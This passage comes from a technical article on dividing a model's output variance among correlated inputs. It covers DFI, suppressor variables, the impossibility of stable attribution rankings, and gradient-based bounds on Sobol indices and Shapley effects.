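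In linear models with standardised normal inputs, DFI divides R² in the same way as a method Genizi published in 1993. The calculation needs only the square root of one matrix, so it avoids evaluating the huge number of groups of inputs that can make exact Shapley effects impractical. For other distributions, Du and colleagues use a version of optimal transport that spreads each data point over a range of positions, which also works for discrete inputs.

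They prove that an input gets a score of zero if it is independent of the other inputs and does not help predict the target. The coordinates' scores add up to the explained variance if the prediction is a sum of one function per coordinate. Otherwise the total is too large, because an interaction between two coordinates counts towards both scores. They also derive confidence intervals, which require accurate estimates of the prediction function and the transformation. The intervals fail for a true score of zero unless the analyst widens them. In simulations with a target coverage of 90%, the intervals contained the true value for unused inputs between 90% and 100% of the time.

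The main experiments compare DFI with other measures on simulated data, using 2,000 cases and random forests. In one, the target is 5x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is unused but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The explained variance is 25. LOCO, a measure of how much worse the prediction gets without an input, should give x₁ only 9, because x₂ can replace much of it. DFI should give 17 to x₁ and 8 to x₂. The estimates followed this pattern, and both DFI and the Shapley value gave x₁ at least 16. Du and colleagues count the credit for x₂ as a success because they want to know which inputs carry predictive information. They do not recommend DFI for choosing a minimal set of inputs, for which LOCO is better suited.

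The results are less favourable in another experiment, where the target is again 5x₁ plus noise but x₂ is now 3x₁² plus noise. Du and colleagues report that DFI and the Shapley value both give x₂ some importance, and argue that x₂ is informative about the size of x₁. But x₂ contains no information about the sign of x₁, so the best prediction of the target from x₂ is always zero. The exact Shapley effect of x₂ is therefore zero, and the positive estimate must be an error. DFI's credit to x₂ is also hard to justify as explained variance. Du and colleagues say this case does not fit their method's assumptions.

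They also applied DFI to 611 HIV samples with 832 features to find which features predict resistance to the antibody VRC01. Groups of features related to the antibody's binding site and to nearby sugar molecules scored highest, in line with an earlier analysis of the same data. This makes the ranking plausible, but the true shares are unknown. The data have more features than samples, and Du and colleagues say the transformation is hard to estimate in this kind of problem.

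### Coordinates that are hard to interpret

A thermometer's correction is a useful input because the laboratory can buy a better thermometer, and energy use compared with houses of the same size also has a clear meaning. Other independent coordinates are harder to interpret. With ten inputs, the last Cholesky coordinate is what remains of one input after removing everything the other nine predict. In the running example, DFI's first coordinate is 1.12x₁ − 0.30x₂, which nobody measures or controls. Kardoš and colleagues warn that indices for transformed inputs need careful interpretation. For instance, in the order that starts with x₁, the 11% belongs to the part of x₂ that x₁ does not predict, so labeling it "x₂" in a chart would mislead readers.

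DFI addresses this objection by carrying the scores back to the original inputs, but the result still depends on which independent coordinates are used. Rotating a set of independent standard normal coordinates gives another such set. One rotation makes the first coordinate a rescaled copy of y, so that coordinate gets all of the variance. Carrying its score back gives 6.25 to x₁ and 4 to x₂, instead of 4.625 and 2.375. The dependent derivatives also give 6.25 and 4.

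The choice of independent coordinates has a particularly large effect on the shares of duplicated inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, Du and colleagues use the inputs' shared value as one coordinate and unrelated noise as the other, and each input gets 100% of the variance. Using the symmetric matrix Σ^½ instead gives each input 50%. In both cases, the coordinates are independent of each other and describe the data perfectly.

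Du and colleagues accept that DFI is a family of measures, one for each choice of transformation. They compare choosing a transformation to choosing a loss function or a baseline in other methods. They advise analysts to state which transformation they used, and to check whether a conclusion holds under other transformations when it depends on small differences in ranking.

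## Whether a share should describe the model or the data

The four views disagree about how to divide a cross term, and also about whether a share should describe the trained model or the data. Some analysts want a share to describe the model, which is a function, so they ask how far the output moves when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Others want it to describe the data, a population of cases in which the inputs vary together, so they ask how much they can learn about the output from an input. Both questions lead to the same shares in a linear model with uncorrelated inputs, but the shares can differ completely when the inputs are correlated.

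### A suppressor variable

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies a model that separates two classes using two inputs. The class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is the class plus noise, x₁ = z + η₁, and the second is only noise, x₂ = η₂. The noises are normal, with variances s₁² and s₂² and correlation c. Since x₂ contains no information about the class, a model given only x₂ could do no better than guess.

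But x₂ does contain information about the noise in x₁. The best prediction of η₁ from x₂ is (cs₁/s₂)x₂, and the best linear rule subtracts it:

f(x) = α[x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂]

The positive constant α only scales the weights so that their squares sum to 1. The rule chooses class +1 when f is positive. x₂ is a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction only by cancelling noise in x₁.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal blood pressure for the patient's age from the measured one, which makes age a suppressor.

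Now set s₁² = 0.8 and c = 0.8, as Wilming and colleagues do in one of their illustrations. The signal has variance 1, so x₁ has variance 1.8. Every term of the output variance contains α², which cancels when we compute shares. Without it, the terms are:

- own term of x₁: 1 + s₁² = 1.8
- own term of x₂: (cs₁/s₂)² × s₂² = c²s₁² = 0.512
- cross term: −2(cs₁/s₂) × cs₁s₂ = −2c²s₁² = −1.024

They add up to 1.288. The variance s₂² has dropped out because it only sets the units of x₂.

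The own-term score of x₂ is 0.512 / (1.8 + 0.512), or 22%. Its signed covariance share is zero, because half of the cross term cancels x₂'s own term.

For the Shapley average, we can use the best linear prediction at each step, as LMG does, because x₁ is not normally distributed. If x₂ comes first, it explains nothing. If x₁ comes first, it explains 1.288² / 1.8 = 0.922, and x₂ adds the remaining 0.366. The average for x₂ is 0.183, or 14% of the variance.

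Rewriting the inputs as uncorrelated coordinates gives x₂ either 0% or 28%, depending on the order.

| Rule | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Own terms, divided by their sum | 78% | 22% |
| Signed covariance | 100% | 0% |
| Shapley average with linear prediction | 86% | 14% |
| Uncorrelated coordinates, x₂ first | 100% | 0% |
| Uncorrelated coordinates, x₁ first | 72% | 28% |

### Importance as association with the target

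Wilming and colleagues argue that an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. By this standard, any share above zero for x₂ is wrong. The standard is a necessary condition, so it shows which inputs must get a share of zero but not how large the other shares should be.

The activation pattern, which Stefan Haufe and co-authors proposed in 2014, meets this condition here. A linear model's weights describe how to combine the inputs into an output. The pattern describes the reverse relationship, which is how each input tends to vary with the output. It is the vector Σg, whose entry for input i is Cov(xᵢ, f). For x₂, the entry has two parts:

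α × cs₁s₂ − α(cs₁/s₂) × s₂² = 0

The first part comes from the correlation between x₂ and x₁, and the second from x₂'s own weight. For x₁, the entry is α[1 + s₁²(1 − c²)], or 1.288α. Wilming and colleagues' formula for x₁ leaves out the 1, which is the signal's variance, but the entry for x₂ is still zero.

The signed covariance share also depends on the input's sensitivity, so it is zero both for a suppressor, whose pattern entry is zero, and for an input that the model ignores. The following table compares the suppressor with an ignored input, x₂ in the earlier model y = x₁, where x₂ has correlation 0.9 with x₁.

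| Measure for x₂ | Suppressor | Ignored input |
|---|---|---|
| Own-term score | 22% | 0% |
| Activation pattern | 0 | 0.9 |
| Signed covariance share | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley effect | 14% | 40.5% |

The own-term score is positive only if the model uses the input, and the activation pattern is positive only if the input is correlated with the output. The signed covariance share is positive only if both conditions hold, while either one can be enough for a positive Shapley effect.

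*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) suggests combining the two criteria by keeping only inputs that are associated with the target and that a conventional method marks as important. In a linear model, the signed covariance share does nearly the same, using the model's output in place of the target.

The association criterion can also exclude an input that helps determine the target. In the running example, y = 2x₁ + x₂, with normal inputs and ρ = −0.5, x₂ is independent of y, although raising x₂ with x₁ fixed raises y. The same paper states that such cancellations can hide a real relationship, but describes them as largely irrelevant in practice. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but partial cancellation is likely to be more common and can make an important input look weakly associated with the target.

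### What happens without the suppressor

Defenders of the own-term score can reply that the model needs x₂ to cancel the noise in x₁. The rule misclassifies about 3% of cases with both inputs, but about 13% if x₂ is fixed at its mean. An engineer who disconnected x₂ because its share was 0% would make the model about four times as error-prone.

Wilming and colleagues' own calculation supports this reply. They analyse pixel flipping, a test that removes an input and measures how much the prediction error grows. For a linear model, they set the input's weight to zero and compute the increase in mean squared error. The increase for x₂ is α²c²s₁², which is exactly its own term:

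(αcs₁/s₂)² × s₂² = α²c²s₁²

For x₂, pixel flipping and the own term are equal because removing x₂ adds its contribution to the model's error. That contribution is uncorrelated with the existing error, so the mean squared error grows by the contribution's variance. Shuffling x₂ instead of removing it doubles the increase, as in the earlier results on permutation importance. The equality does not generally hold for x₁, which is correlated with the target.

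Haufe and colleagues accept that removing a suppressor makes predictions worse. They conclude that removal tests are a poor check on explanations, because a method that highlights x₂ will pass them and may still mislead its users. For example, a physician who sees that age has a share of 22% may wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease. One who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may instead reject a good model for using it.

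A fairness auditor could make a similar mistake. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute, such as sex. The attribute may help predict job performance, or the model may use it to remove an irrelevant difference from another input. In the suppressor model, the output has no correlation with x₂. A regulator who demanded that x₂ be deleted from the rule would create the dependence that the rule had removed, raising the correlation to 0.53.

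The data-side argument also has a weakness, because some changes affect only one of the correlated inputs. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a model's sensitivities may be useful for debugging, but they object that correlated inputs cannot be changed independently. As a patient grows older, blood pressure does tend to change too, and the model's output stays the same on average, so the dependent derivative of x₂ is zero. But a typing error in the patient's age changes only x₂, and the output moves by the full sensitivity. The own-term score is the right measure for the typing error, and the activation pattern for how outputs differ between younger and older patients.

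Haufe and colleagues also distinguish between users. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which inputs the model uses, while a physician may need to know which are biologically relevant. They conclude that no single explanation can serve every user. This seems right, and it weakens the case for always making association a condition of importance. The condition suits the physician, but it would lead the developer to delete x₂.

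### Two identical inputs

Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading, so x₁ = x₂. The models y = x₁ and y = x₂ then have identical outputs on every data point.

A rule that uses only the data, meaning the values of the inputs and the output, must give the same shares for both models. If the rule also gives zero to any ignored input, x₂ must get zero because the first model ignores it, and x₁ must get zero because the second model ignores it. Both inputs then get zero, although the output varies. No rule can therefore meet all three of these conditions:

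- it depends only on the data
- it gives zero to an input that the model ignores
- its shares add up to 100%

Own-term scores and signed covariance shares violate the first condition because they use the model's sensitivities, and so give 100% to whichever thermometer the model uses. Shapley effects violate the second by giving each thermometer 50%. The variance left unexplained when all other inputs are known violates the third because it is zero for both thermometers.

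For any number t, the model y = tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂ also has the same outputs as the two models on the data.

| Model | Own terms | Signed covariance shares | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 4 and 1 | 200% and −100% | 50% and 50% |

Training produces some value of t, but the data don't determine which. Ridge regression would give ½ because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. Another method might give a value that depends on the order of the columns or on a random seed.

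Someone who wants to learn about temperature doesn't need to know which thermometer the model happened to learn to use, so 50% each is a sensible answer. A maintenance engineer should use the own-term scores, because if the first thermometer breaks, y = x₁ fails while y = x₂ keeps working.

The argument holds exactly only when the inputs are perfect duplicates. At a correlation of 0.99, y = x₁ and y = x₂ have different outputs on some cases, so a rule based on the data can distinguish them. Proportional marginal effects do, and give the ignored input a share of zero. But if the model is trained on a noisy target, a small sample may not show which of the two thermometers the target follows.

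### The Attribution Impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a related result about rankings. They consider a set of trained models and a score φⱼ(f) ≥ 0 for the importance of input j in model f. They then define three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful:** the ranking places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model f.
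- **Complete:** for every pair of inputs, the ranking places one above the other.

Their theorem assumes what they call the Rashomon property: for every pair of inputs in a correlated group, some model scores the first input higher and another scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must place one of the two inputs above the other, say j above k, and a stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But some model gives k the higher score, so a faithful ranking must place k above j for that model. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof by computer.

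The theorem relies mostly on the Rashomon property, and a further theorem gives conditions under which that property holds. Suppose that swapping two inputs leaves the joint distribution of the inputs and the target unchanged, and that swapping their roles in any allowed model gives another allowed model. Then any allowed model that gives the two inputs unequal scores has a counterpart with the same expected error and the scores swapped. The models y = x₁ and y = x₂ are such a pair.

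The theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking for one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed training pipeline with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. The conflict arises when someone retrains the model, or expects one ranking to hold for every model that fits the data equally well.

Caraker and colleagues' main examples of scores are SHAP values averaged over cases, but the theorem also covers any variance share that has the Rashomon property. Own-term scores have it in the two-thermometer example, because 100% goes to a different input in each model. Signed covariance shares have it too, and although they can be negative, the proof never uses the condition that scores are non-negative.

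Shapley effects lack the property when two inputs are identical, because the inputs tie in every model. Faithfulness then imposes no order on them, so even an alphabetical ranking would meet all three definitions. Caraker and colleagues extend the theorem to a version of SHAP that accounts for correlation, but that argument also needs a model with unequal scores. Their set-up assumes correlations strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes exact duplicates.

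At correlations below 1, Shapley effects can change order too. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One training run might produce 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ and another 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂. Each model has a mean squared error of 0.002, while the target's variance is 3.8.

| Rule | 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ | 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Own terms, divided by their sum | 60% and 40% | 40% and 60% |
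| Signed covariance | 55% and 45% | 45% and 55% |
| Shapley effect | 51% and 49% | 49% and 51% |

The theorem applies to all three rules, because the order changes under each. But under the theorem, a change from 51% to 49% counts the same as one from 60% to 40%. Few readers would draw a conclusion from the smaller change, so the theorem is a stronger objection to publishing ranks than to publishing shares.

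Caraker and colleagues also measured the flip rate, which is how often two inputs swap places in the SHAP ranking when boosted decision trees are retrained. A flip rate of 50% is equivalent to a coin toss. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of the size of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of 2%. Correlation alone therefore does not make a ranking unstable. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10%. These results suggest that the Rashomon property is common for SHAP, but they do not cover variance shares.

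### Reporting groups and terms

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds and averaging their scores, so that interchangeable inputs get equal scores. If half of the training runs produce y = x₁ and half produce y = x₂, the average own-term scores are 50% each, the same as the Shapley effects. These averages describe the data and the training method, and they can be wrong for the one model in use. Averaging can also require many models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer dataset, the flip rate was still 30% with 25 models.

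The other option is to report a total for each group of correlated inputs. For a group u, this is the variance of the group's combined contribution:

g_uᵀΣ_uu g_u

The group total includes each member's own term and the cross terms between members. For the two thermometers, the total is 1 for every value of t, because tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂ is always the same quantity. In the example with weights of 1.1 and 0.9, both models have a total of 3.802. The group total is therefore stable when the individual shares are not, and it remains faithful to each model.

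The rules also differ much less in their group totals than in their individual shares. In the earlier model y = 2a + b + 3c, where only b and c are correlated, signed covariance shares and Shapley effects divide the variance between b and c very differently, but both give the pair 79% in total. Adding only the own terms of b and c, without their cross term, would give a different total.

Caraker and colleagues first group inputs whose correlation is above 0.5 in absolute value. They recommend reporting a group's total importance together with the flip rate within the group, and describing unstable members as interchangeable. This works well for thermometers but hides what a suppressor does. The two inputs of the suppressor model have a correlation of 0.53, so they would form one group with 100% of the variance. That total does not show that x₁ contains the signal and x₂ only cancels noise.

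A table of all the terms does show this. As percentages of the output variance, the terms in the suppressor model are:

| Term | Share of the output variance |
|---|---|
| Own term of x₁ | 140% |
| Own term of x₂ | 40% |
| Cross term | −80% |

The large negative cross term shows that the two contributions offset each other. The terms also distinguish x₂ from an input the model ignores, as the structural and correlative parts of a share do. Also reporting each input's correlation with the target would help users who need to know about association, such as the physician.

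The table can change when the model is retrained, as the thermometers' own terms do, so it describes only one trained model. It also grows quickly, from 55 terms for 10 inputs to 5,050 for 100. For a model with many inputs, the analyst can report a total for each group and list separate terms only within the groups that matter.

The report should list the cross terms between groups separately. Correlations too weak to put inputs in the same group can still add up, as in the earlier case of a thousand inputs with correlations of 0.01. If the sum of these cross terms is large, the group totals do not account for the output variance, and the analyst needs either larger groups or a rule for dividing the remainder.

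## How far the first-order approximation can be trusted

The examples so far have mostly been linear models, for which the linearised variance gᵀΣg is exact. For a curved model, gᵀΣg uses the slope at a single point, usually the mean of the inputs, and the slope elsewhere can be very different.

If y = x², where x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient is 2x. This is 0 at the mean, so the linearised variance is 0. The true variance is E[x⁴] − E[x²]² = 3 − 1 = 2. An analyst who relied on the gradient would conclude that x has no effect on y, although x determines y completely.

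The estimate can also be far too high. The function tanh, which many neural networks use, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. For y = tanh(5x) with the same input, the slope at the mean is 5, so the linearised variance is 25. The true variance is about 0.84, and it cannot exceed 1 because y stays between −1 and 1. Expanding around x = 2 instead, where the curve is almost flat, gives a linearised variance of almost zero.

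The error depends on how far the input varies. If x has a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1, the linearised variance of tanh(5x) is 0.0625 and the true variance is about 0.056. For independent inputs, a theorem in Kucherenko and Iooss's 2014 survey, *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, bounds the output variance that involves xᵢ. If the absolute slope with respect to xᵢ always lies between c and C, this variance lies between c²σᵢ² and C²σᵢ². For example, if the slope stays between 1.9 and 2.1, the variance is between 3.61σᵢ² and 4.41σᵢ².

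### Second-order corrections

JCGM advises laboratories to add higher-order terms when the curvature is significant. For uncorrelated normal inputs, the most important ones are

Σᵢ Σⱼ [½(∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)² + (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂³f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ²)] σᵢ²σⱼ²

where both sums run over all the inputs and the derivatives are those at the mean. For x², the second derivative is 2 and the third is 0, so the correction is ½ × 2² = 2, which is the whole variance.

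For tanh(5x), the correction makes the estimate worse. The first three derivatives at the mean are 5, 0 and −250, so the correction is 5 × (−250) = −1,250 and the corrected variance is −1,225, which is impossible. With the smaller standard deviation of 0.05, the corrected variance is 0.055, closer to the true 0.056 than the original 0.0625. The correction therefore helps when the curve bends gently over the input's range, but not when the curve is steep and levels off within that range.

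JCGM works through a case in which the correction changes the result only slightly but changes the shares more. A laboratory measures a 50 mm end gauge, a metal block that serves as a length reference, by comparing it with a standard block. The temperature's deviation from the intended 20 °C has a standard uncertainty of 0.41 °C. If both blocks have the same temperature and expand at the same rate, the deviation affects them equally and cancels out of the comparison. The laboratory's best estimate is that they do, so the sensitivity to the deviation is zero, and so is the deviation's first-order term in the output variance.

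The laboratory is not certain that the blocks expand at the same rate, however, and the model multiplies any difference in rate by the temperature deviation. This product adds an uncertainty of 11.7 nm, and a smaller second-order term adds 1.7 nm. Together they raise the standard uncertainty of the length from 32 nm to 34 nm. The product supplies 12% of the total variance, although the temperature deviation had a first-order share of zero. The difference in rate and the temperature deviation share this 12% even though they are uncorrelated, so an interaction in the model can create shared variance just as a correlation can.

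In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) study curvature that comes from the quantity being explained. They train several neural networks and measure uncertainty as the variance of the networks' predictions for an input x. Even if every network is linear, with weights w, this variance is xᵀCov(w)x, which is quadratic in x. They argue that the plain gradient of this variance misses its second-order structure, so they explain each network's prediction separately, for example with gradient times input, and take the covariance of these explanations across the networks.

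For linear networks, the result is a table with entries xᵢxⱼCov(wᵢ, wⱼ). These are the terms of gᵀΣg, except that the weights vary and the input values act as sensitivities. To get one score per input, Bley and colleagues either keep only the input's diagonal entry, which matches the own term, or add half of what the input shares with others, which matches the numerator of the signed covariance share.

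### Averaging squared gradients

Another remedy is to compute the gradient at many points drawn from the inputs' distribution. Averaging the gradient itself is not enough, because positive and negative slopes cancel. For x², the average slope is zero. Squaring the slopes first prevents this and gives

νᵢ = E[gᵢ²]

which sensitivity analysts call a derivative-based global sensitivity measure. Multiplying it by σᵢ² gives an averaged own term. This is 4 for x² and 2.64 for tanh(5x), compared with true variances of 2 and 0.84. Both figures are too high. For tanh(5x), 2.64 is still much closer to the true variance than 25 was. For x², 4 is as far from the true variance as 0 was, but it no longer suggests that x has no effect.

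According to Kucherenko and Iooss, these derivative-based measures generalise Morris's screening method, which changes one input at a time by a large step and averages the effects. Derivatives detect features of the model that are narrower than the step, which Morris's method can miss. If the software can differentiate the model backwards from its output, computing all the derivatives at a point takes at most four to six times as long as running the model once.

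The average squared gradient's sensitivity to narrow features is a weakness when those features are noise. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to y = x changes the output by at most 0.01 and raises its variance by only about 0.00005. But it also adds 10 cos(1000x) to the slope, which raises the average squared gradient from 1 to about 51. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) also reports numerical tests in which derivative-based measures were less stable on noisy functions than the alternative it proposes.

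### A bound on the total Sobol index

For independent inputs, the averaged own term is precisely related to the total Sobol index. To define the index, we split the model into a constant, a function of each single input, a function of each pair, and so on. Each function must average to zero over any one of its inputs, which makes the split unique and the functions uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add up to Var(y). The total Sobol index Tᵢ is the fraction of Var(y) that comes from the functions involving xᵢ.

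For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs, the three parts of y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ each have variance 1. The total index of each input is 2/3. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

The relationship rests on the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary given its slope. For a normal input x with variance σ² and a smooth function h, it is

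Var(h(x)) ≤ σ²E[h′(x)²]

The inequality can be proved by writing h as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when the input is normal. If the polynomial of degree k contributes Vₖ to the variance on the left, it contributes kVₖ to the right. The left side is then V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + … and the right side is V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …, so the right side is at least as large, and the two are equal only if h is linear. The function x² is a constant plus a Hermite polynomial of degree 2, so its averaged own term is exactly twice its variance.

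Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, use the inequality to derive a bound on Tᵢ. Let u be the sum of all the functions that involve xᵢ. The rest of the model does not change with xᵢ, so the slope of u with respect to xᵢ is gᵢ. Now fix the other inputs. This makes u a function of xᵢ alone, with mean zero, so the average of u² over xᵢ is at most σᵢ² times the average of gᵢ². Averaging both sides over the other inputs gives Var(u) ≤ σᵢ²νᵢ, and dividing by Var(y) gives

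Tᵢ ≤ σᵢ²E[gᵢ²] / Var(y)

The right-hand side is an own-term score computed with the average squared gradient. It is an upper bound on the total Sobol index, though it is sometimes mistaken for the index itself. The two are equal if the model is a straight line in xᵢ whenever the other inputs are fixed, as in x₁x₂. For y = x₁ + x₂² with independent standard normal inputs, the total index of x₂ is 67% and the bound is 133%.

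The bounds can also rank inputs in the wrong order. In y = 1.7x₁ + x₂², x₁ accounts for 59% of the variance and x₂ for 41%, but their bounds are 59% and 82%. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that the two rankings are reliably similar only for linear and nearly linear models. The bound is more useful for screening. If an input's bound is below 5%, for example, its total index must be too, so the analyst can treat the input as unimportant without computing the index.

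The average gradient gives a matching lower bound for a normal input:

σᵢ²E[gᵢ]² / Var(y) ≤ Tᵢ

Kucherenko and Iooss print a weaker version that depends on the input's mean, but measuring the input from its mean gives this one.

For inputs that are not normal, the own term needs a different multiplier. An input spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, but the Poincaré inequality requires 1/π², which is 22% larger. If the variance is used instead, the averaged own term may not be an upper bound on the input's share of the output variance. For y = cos(πx), the input accounts for 100% of the output variance, but the averaged own term calculated with 1/12 is only 82% of it.

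For some distributions, no multiplier works. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A model that outputs 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second has a slope of zero at every data point, but its output variance is 1/4. Data that form separate clusters can cause the same problem.

The bound also depends on the scale of the inputs. For the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, the bound is 50% for each, which equals each input's actual share. If the analyst first converts the inputs to percentiles, as the Rosenblatt transformation does, the average squared gradient becomes infinite, because a small change in percentile near 0 or 100 means a very large change in the input.

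### Bounds for correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, the split into uncorrelated functions is no longer available. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that analysts can still compute Sobol indices in this case but can no longer read them as percentages of explained variance. Gradients do still bound the total variance. If the inputs are jointly normal,

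E[g]ᵀΣE[g] ≤ Var(y) ≤ E[gᵀΣg]

The upper bound follows from writing the inputs in Cholesky coordinates, x = μ + Lz. The gradient with respect to z is Lᵀg, whose squared length is gᵀΣg, so the Poincaré inequality for z gives the bound. Heredia (2026) obtains this bound by a similar change of coordinates in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*.

The lower bound follows from Stein's identity. When the inputs are normal, their covariances with the output y are ΣE[g], so the best linear prediction of y has the average gradient E[g] as its coefficients. The variance of this prediction is E[g]ᵀΣE[g], which cannot exceed the variance of y.

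The bounds are fairly old. *Stein-type covariance identities* (2018) attributes the one-input version to Chernoff, and *A note on a variance bound* (2011) credits Chen with the upper bound for correlated normal inputs. The following table tests the bounds with four models whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Model | Linearised variance at the mean | Lower bound | True variance | Upper bound |
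|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| tanh(5x) | 25 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 2.64 |
| x₁x₂, ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 2x₁ + x₂, ρ = 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The linearised variance at the mean can lie far outside the bounds, as it does for tanh(5x). The gap between the bounds measures how much the gradient varies from case to case, and it is zero for a linear model. An analyst with normal inputs can therefore check the linear approximation by computing gradients at a sample of points and comparing the two bounds. If they are close, the model is nearly linear over the range of the data.

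Even a narrow gap between the bounds does not determine the inputs' shares. The upper bound for x₁x₂ is the sum of an averaged own term of 1 for each input and an averaged cross term of 0.5. Dividing that 0.5 between x₁ and x₂ requires choosing a rule, just as it does in a linear model.

### Sharper bounds

Higher derivatives can narrow the gap. Deslandes and Houdré (2024), in *Variance Bounds*, give exact expansions of the variance for normal inputs. With one input, the first expansion is

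Var(y) = σ²E[f′]² + ½σ⁴E[f″]² + …

Every term is non-negative, so stopping early gives a lower bound. JCGM's second-order correction is an approximation to this expansion, which uses derivatives at the mean and drops terms beyond σ⁴. The second expansion starts from the upper bound and alternates in sign:

Var(y) = σ²E[f′²] − ½σ⁴E[f″²] + …

For x², both expansions give exactly 2 after two terms. For tanh(5x), the first two terms of the alternating expansion are about 2.6 and −26.2. Their sum is a negative lower bound on the variance, which is uninformative because variance is never below zero.

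Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*, use only first derivatives but multiply each squared derivative by a weight that depends on the input's value. The analyst chooses a curve that always rises or always falls, and the method constructs the weight that makes the bound exact for that curve. For an input spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight for a straight line is x(1 − x)/2. If y = x, the weighted bound on the total index is then 100%, compared with 122% without the weight. An analyst who does not know the shape of an input's effect can estimate it from data. In a flood model, the weights clearly improved the bounds.

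The weights can also handle correlated inputs, as long as the inputs fall into groups that are independent of each other. For a group u of jointly normal inputs, the bound on the fraction of variance that involves the group is

E[g_uᵀΣ_uu g_u] / Var(y)

which is the average of the group total from linear models. Heredia tested bounds of this kind on a flood model with eight inputs, six of them in three correlated pairs. One pair, for example, contained the river's flow rate and a coefficient for the roughness of its bed. Each estimate used the model's output and gradient at only 80 sample points. With the dependence of normal variables, the new bounds were closer to the true indices than unweighted ones for every group. They were also very accurate, except for the effect of the dyke's height on cost. When the inputs depended on each other most strongly at low values, the bound for flow rate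 and roughness was poor as well.

For independent inputs, gradients can help estimate the Sobol indices themselves, as well as bound them. Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions*. They write the model as a weighted sum of standard functions that are uncorrelated and have uncorrelated slopes, such as Hermite polynomials for normal inputs. The same weights can then be estimated from both the model's outputs and its gradients. Each index is a sum of squared weights divided by the total. The method estimated the indices accurately from limited data on a flood model with several unusual input distributions.

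### Shapley effects when the inputs vary little

Broto and colleagues proved that when inputs are jointly normal and their variances shrink together, a linear approximation based on the gradient at the mean gives Shapley effects, one kind of variance share, with an error that falls at least in proportion to the variances. Halving the standard deviations therefore cuts the error to about a quarter or less. The model must be smooth near the mean and have a non-zero gradient there, and the correlations must not approach ±1.

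They use the example y = x₁ + x₂², where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance v, to show that this rate cannot be improved in general. The gradient at the mean attributes all of the variance to x₁, but the two terms have variances v and 2v², so the true share of x₂ is 2v/(1 + 2v).

| Input variance v | True share of x₂ | Share of x₂ from the gradient at the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
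| 0.1 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0% |

The condition on the gradient is necessary. In y = x₁² + 2x₂², the true shares are 20% and 80% at every v, but the gradient at the mean is zero, so the linear approximation has zero variance and its shares are undefined.

Broto and colleagues also tested the approximation on a function of four correlated inputs:

f(x) = cos(x₁)x₂ + sin(x₂) + 2cos(x₃)x₁ − sin(x₄)

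They shrank the covariance matrix step by step and compared 200 sampling estimates of the true Shapley effects with three linear approximations. One used the exact gradient, another used differences between model runs one standard deviation on either side of the mean, and the third was a linear regression on 40 runs. All three approached the sampling estimates, the regression more slowly than the other two. The bound on the regression's error shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation instead of the variance. The linear approximation was far faster than sampling.

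A second theorem covers inputs that are averages of many independent observations. It does not require the inputs to be exactly normal, because averaging makes their distribution nearly normal and also reduces its variance. Many laboratory measurements are such averages, so the linear approximation is well justified for measurement error. Averaging does not shrink the differences between cases in a dataset, so the theorem does not justify the approximation for those differences.

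### Interactions that look like separate effects

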